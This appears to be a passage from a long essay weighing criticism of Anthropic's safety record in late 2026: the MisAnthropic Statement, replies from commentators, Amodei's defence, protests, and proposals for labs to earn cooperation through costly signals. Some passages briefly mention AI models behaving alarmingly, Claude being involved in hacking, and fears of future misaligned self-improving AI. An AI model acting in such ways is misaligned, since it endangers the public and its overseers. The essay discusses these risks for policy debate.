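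Anthropic also uses safety to promote itself. Its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed the company's "safety-first" culture from the Nasdaq stage hours before trading began, according to Nolan. But a company that really was safer would say the same thing.

Anthropic published and explained the biggest change, the February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word fits some earlier edits better. The leaked bill supports the lobbying charge, though Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53.

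Whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" depends on the standard. The Future of Life Institute's index gave it the best overall grade of any lab, but gave no lab more than a D+ for existential safety. Three weeks before the statement, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

### Objections from people who didn't join

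The statement's website lists about ninety names, but not Mowshowitz's or Scott Alexander's. Alexander had already attacked a cruder version of the branding charge in October, commentators' claim that AI companies invent dangers to raise their share prices. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of such "doom marketing".

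In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

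This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks the warnings are fake, but the statement makes a different criticism, that Anthropic benefits from a reputation for safety its conduct doesn't justify. That could be true even if Dario Amodei has been frightened of AI since he was a student.

Other objections come from earlier disputes about Anthropic. One advocate decided he had been wrong to criticise Anthropic more than its competitors. He would rather a capabilities engineer who can't be talked out of the work did it at Anthropic, or failing that at Google DeepMind, because both have safety teams and a better safety culture. His advice fits the example of Lab A and Lab B, as long as the engineer doesn't help Anthropic get further ahead.

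Readers of a long list of accusations against Anthropic complained that it aimed mainly to lower trust in the company. One reader would have preferred a few provable claims, each tied to a clear standard that Anthropic had violated. The MisAnthropic Statement has the same weakness, since it gives no dates or evidence for its charges.

### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement point by point. Its spokesperson told Nolan, for an article about the wider split, that the company wants a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety, and that it remains true to its vision. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

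Amodei had given a much fuller defence in October, in reply to Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate who investigates AI companies. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call for pacing |
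| The weaker third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | The company needed flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming hacking by Claude on misconfiguration, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei then listed things that had cost Anthropic money in the past year. It had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the Pentagon. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models after trials of whether they could help someone build a weapon gave worrying results. It had committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these actions far outweighed Calvin's list.

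Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. But neither list can really offset the other. Amodei's is good evidence that he and his colleagues care about safety, while much of Calvin's is about how fast they are making AI more powerful, and a company can sincerely care about safety while doing a great deal to advance AI.

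### Soares and Raemon on Anthropic's ideals

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and posts as So8res, starts by assuming that lab leaders are sincere when they say that superintelligence has a sizeable chance of destroying humanity, and that they are building it because they can't stop the race and can at least do so more safely than others. He isn't sure whether building it for that reason is moral. But he is confident that anyone who does has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances", and he thinks Anthropic isn't doing that.

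This is a good test because it requires a company to try to end the race it says it is forced into, not just to be more careful than OpenAI. But no organisation could do "everything possible", and the charge of hypocrisy depends on how dangerous Amodei thinks AI is. Soares quotes him telling a television interviewer that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". If Amodei meant it, he is acting more consistently than Soares suggests, and their main disagreement is about the size of the risk.

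In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raymond Arnold (Raemon, 2026) explained why he would be outside Anthropic's offices for the Ban RSI rally. He credits Amodei with real convictions and a willingness to stand up for some important principles. As he understands the plan, Anthropic wants to race to the most capable AI it can still align and then use that AI to improve the world's position, rather than align a vast superintelligence directly.

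He doesn't completely rule this out. But he thinks Anthropic underestimates how hard alignment is and greatly overestimates its ability to stop at the right moment. He points out that start-up founders tend to believe too strongly in their plans, which is normally fine because even those who fail often achieve a lot. He thinks self-improving AI leaves no room for mistakes of that size. He also thinks Anthropic's haste makes OpenAI more eager to pursue self-improving AI. That is hard to prove, but Amodei's "race to the top" assumes that rivals copy Anthropic, and they could copy its speed as easily as its safety practices.

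According to Raemon, Anthropic's staff feel that critics ignore how hard they work on safety and accuse them of thinking alignment is easy. He replies that there is a difference between a hard problem and one so hard that the company's whole strategy can't work. He wants employees to use their time and social capital to argue with their leaders, or to ask politicians to stop every lab, unless they have a very strong reason to carry on with their jobs.

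### Was the protest too friendly?

*The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a rally that was well attended and energetic but, in Tadepalli's view, much too nice. Some signs made sense only to insiders, and one, addressed to the company, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". After the crowd cheered a speaker's shout of "shut it down!", the speaker took the microphone again to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli feared that a reporter would see a family squabble and conclude that nothing urgent was happening.

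He compares the rally with the University of California graduate students' strike of 2022, which he helped organise. Most students he spoke to liked their supervisors and worried about upsetting them. The organisers didn't soften their message, but explained that the dispute was collective rather than personal, and every professor he talked to understood. He expects Anthropic employees who already worry about self-improving AI to understand too.

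The comparison is useful but imperfect. A strike hurts a university whatever the strikers' tone, because graduate students stop working. Protesters outside a lab don't work there, so they depend more on persuading people who do. And the professors weren't responsible for graduate students' pay, while some Anthropic employees build the systems the protesters want to ban.

Tadepalli also quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who reported that some employees had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better models even if its competitors continued. Amodei rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. His urging suggests that messages aimed at employees do reach them, though it doesn't show that polite messages work better.

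Tadepalli is probably right that advocates can criticise a company forcefully without losing the staff who agree with them. The speaker with the microphone was right too, because the campaign wants to ban only one activity. A demand can be blunt and still accurate, but insults are riskier, as the OpenAI alignment researcher's reaction to Nazi comparisons showed.

### Should a lab shut itself down?

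One safety advocate thinks one of the frontier companies, no matter which, should close and announce that it is too afraid of causing human extinction to continue. He doubts the claim, often made by companies, that stopping would achieve nothing because somebody else would build the technology. If a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut down over this danger, he argues, governments would find the danger much harder to dismiss, and other labs would learn that at least one competitor was willing to stop.

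He admits that a lab can't do any more safety research once it closes, and suggests that it could instead spend all its remaining money on safety and international coordination. He thinks Anthropic could do this legally because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a social purpose against profit. He doesn't expect a shutdown to solve the problem by itself, but he expects it to do better than racing while researching safety on the side.

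A reader replied that most people would take a shutdown as a sign that the AI bubble was bursting. That was more plausible for a company losing money than it would be for Anthropic today. A greater difficulty is that competitors would make offers to the company's engineers within days, and might do the same to the owners of the chips it had agreed to rent.

Whether the most careful lab should close depends mainly on how likely closing is to persuade governments to act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a binding international slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, while losing that lab would raise it by 1 point. Closing would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of causing the slowdown. Nobody knows whether the real chance is above that, and a lab would get only one attempt.

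The advocate's best point holds even if no lab should close now. He asks under what conditions a safety-minded company should shut down, and how outsiders would know that it would do so. Anthropic's pledge to pause was a partial answer, but the company has since withdrawn it.

### Anthropic's own case

Amodei argues that a careful company changes the industry by showing that careful methods are practical, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. Other labs have little reason to study a company that is falling behind. The argument has some support, since other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Altman promised to follow when Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators offices and badges.

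Commercial success also brings political influence. Congressional offices wanted to know what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, and they would have been less interested in the opinions of a small research institute. Amodei says the company pushed for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. If Anthropic alone stopped developing frontier models, it would probably lose much of this influence within a year, and the companies still at the frontier would be ones that critics consider worse.

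*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) concludes that the strategy is deeply flawed, but first gives several arguments for it. Anthropic has one of the very few complete plans for reaching lasting safety. Its models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If the risk of misaligned AI were negligible, its strategy might be the best available.

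CA23 describes the plan much as Raemon does: Anthropic races to the most capable AI it can control, pauses to use its lead for alignment research, and then finishes the job. But CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted the next day would use up about half of a four-week lead each time, if rivals kept working and Anthropic's other research stopped.

A few weeks is very little time to solve a problem that Anthropic's own researchers call unsolved. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Evan Hubinger considers today's models low risk but said the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment for future self-improving systems. So the plan works only if alignment proves fairly easy, or if a law or treaty makes everyone else wait as well. Lobbying is therefore central to Anthropic's strategy, and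 it is what disappoints Raemon most. He thinks staying at the frontier could have been worthwhile if the company had used its position to argue for much stronger laws.

| What Anthropic's strategy assumes | What would support it | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy its safety practices | They adopt expensive ones and keep them | They copy the paperwork, or the speed | OpenAI promised to embed evaluators, but several labs have weakened their pause pledges |
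| Success buys better laws | It helps pass a law that slows it down | Its bills are weaker than those already on offer | It backed SB 53, then circulated the weak draft |
| It will slow down when it matters | Outsiders confirm a delay that costs it its lead | It speeds up whenever a rival gets close | A six-week delay and an experimental 14-day wait |
| Stopping alone would do more harm than good | Less careful labs are close behind | Governments or rivals respond to one lab's pause | The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and no lab has tried stopping |

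The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how the first assumption could fail. When labs loosen their commitments in order to keep up with competitors, AI development gets faster, which gives every lab a reason to loosen them again. If this effect is the stronger one, Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the race worse even though its own conduct is better than average.

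A reader of Raemon's post pointed out that it is hard to persuade outsiders that Anthropic in particular is heading for disaster, because they have seen more alarming behaviour from OpenAI's models than from Claude. Critics can answer that the failure they fear would come suddenly, from a future model. But then good behaviour from Claude can't count as evidence against them, so they should say what would. A reasonable candidate is several years of increasingly capable models whose behaviour outside evaluators can explain as well as observe.

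### Cooperation that a lab has to earn

Advocates can decide how to deal with Anthropic without first settling whether it is good. They can offer more cooperation to any lab that takes steps requiring sacrifices an insincere company wouldn't make. Economists call such a step a costly signal.

An action is stronger evidence of a lab's sincerity the more likely sincere labs are to take it compared with insincere ones. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is sincere. If 90% of sincere labs and 70% of insincere ones would publish an essay about responsibility, the essay should raise her estimate only to about 56%. If 40% of sincere labs and only 5% of insincere ones would give up control over evaluators' reports, that step should raise it to about 89%.

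The critic who warned about scope control and frame control in September 2026 proposed this approach on LessWrong. The post listed steps labs could take, roughly from hardest to easiest to explain without good faith, and gave a probability for each that at least one frontier lab would take it within a year.

| Step | Critic's probability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently support a US bill to pause capabilities work within three years, if other countries agree | 1% | Not taken, though Anthropic has endorsed having the option of a verified international pause |
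| Spend over 1% of training compute on drawing out models' full abilities in tests, and apply a sixfold safety margin to outside evaluators' danger thresholds | 5% | No known case |
| Give up approval rights over outside evaluators' publications | 10% | Partly taken. METR can state its conclusions about Anthropic freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
| Increase its funding for the Frontier Model Forum more than a hundredfold | 30% | No known case |
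| Publish an account of an incident before outsiders discover it | 20% | No clear case. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack came after the attack had hit another company |
| Back a law that hurts its business and that it used to oppose | 40% | Not clearly taken. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but a principle isn't a bill |
| Support the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed federal law | 60% | No known endorsement |

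The probabilities add up to 1.66, so the critic expected labs to take one or two of the seven steps within a year. At an even pace, the labs would have completed about 0.4 of a step by early December. They have completed none, but that is still only weak evidence about their sincerity.

The list also leaves out that Anthropic later delayed a training run and gave a METR team employee-like access. Both steps were probably more burdensome for Anthropic than supporting the Kill Switch Act, which the critic considers limited. Advocates who publish conditions should be willing to accept equivalent steps, but if they accept them too readily, a lab can choose whichever is easiest for it.

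Conditional treatment also requires advocates to respond when a lab does something hard. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks and gets the same criticism as before, it learns that delaying doesn't reduce criticism. A critic can acknowledge a step and still ask for more, as Lifland did when he calculated how little the November measures would slow AI down. The MisAnthropic Statement can't work this way because it sets no condition that Anthropic could meet.

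The critic wanted much more pressure on every major lab, but worried that the most open companies would publish less if they got the worst treatment. In the critic's view, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed more about their efforts than Amazon, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which is a reason to be harder on those five.

### Friendly and hostile groups at the same time

One organisation will struggle to embed staff at Anthropic while telling the public to reject the company, but separate organisations can each take one of these roles, and they already do. Nobody on the statement's website gives METR or Redwood Research as an affiliation, and nobody from the Ban RSI campaign needs access inside the companies.

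Evaluators and campaigners can help each other without planning to. Evaluators uncover information that campaigners can use, and one sign at the November rally read "What did METR see?" Campaigners make it more valuable for a lab to have a respected evaluator on its premises. Confrontation may also slightly raise support for moderate groups, if the public can tell them from the confrontational ones.

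These roles undercut each other when a lab can cite its work with some groups to dismiss criticism from others. In the same autumn that Amodei invited METR into the company, he told staff to stop listening to activists. An executive could honestly say that independent experts are checking the models and that the activists are uninformed. METR can limit this by stating which questions it was not asked to judge, such as whether anyone should be building self-improving AI at all.

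Hostile groups can do damage too. If they call every evaluator a captive of the labs, they discredit the source of their own best evidence, and good researchers may avoid the work. If a lab responds to public attacks by shutting out all outsiders, the friendly groups lose access over something they didn't do. So far Anthropic has let more evaluators in, but it could reverse course if public criticism got bad enough.

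Groups that play several roles are the hardest for the public to interpret. The Center for AI Safety does technical research and lobbying, and it organised the campaign against Anthropic. Its director became an adviser to xAI, a competing lab, in 2023. Nobody has shown that this influenced the statement. But xAI got an F in the index that ranked Anthropic first, and a campaign that made the same charges against both companies would be much harder to dismiss.
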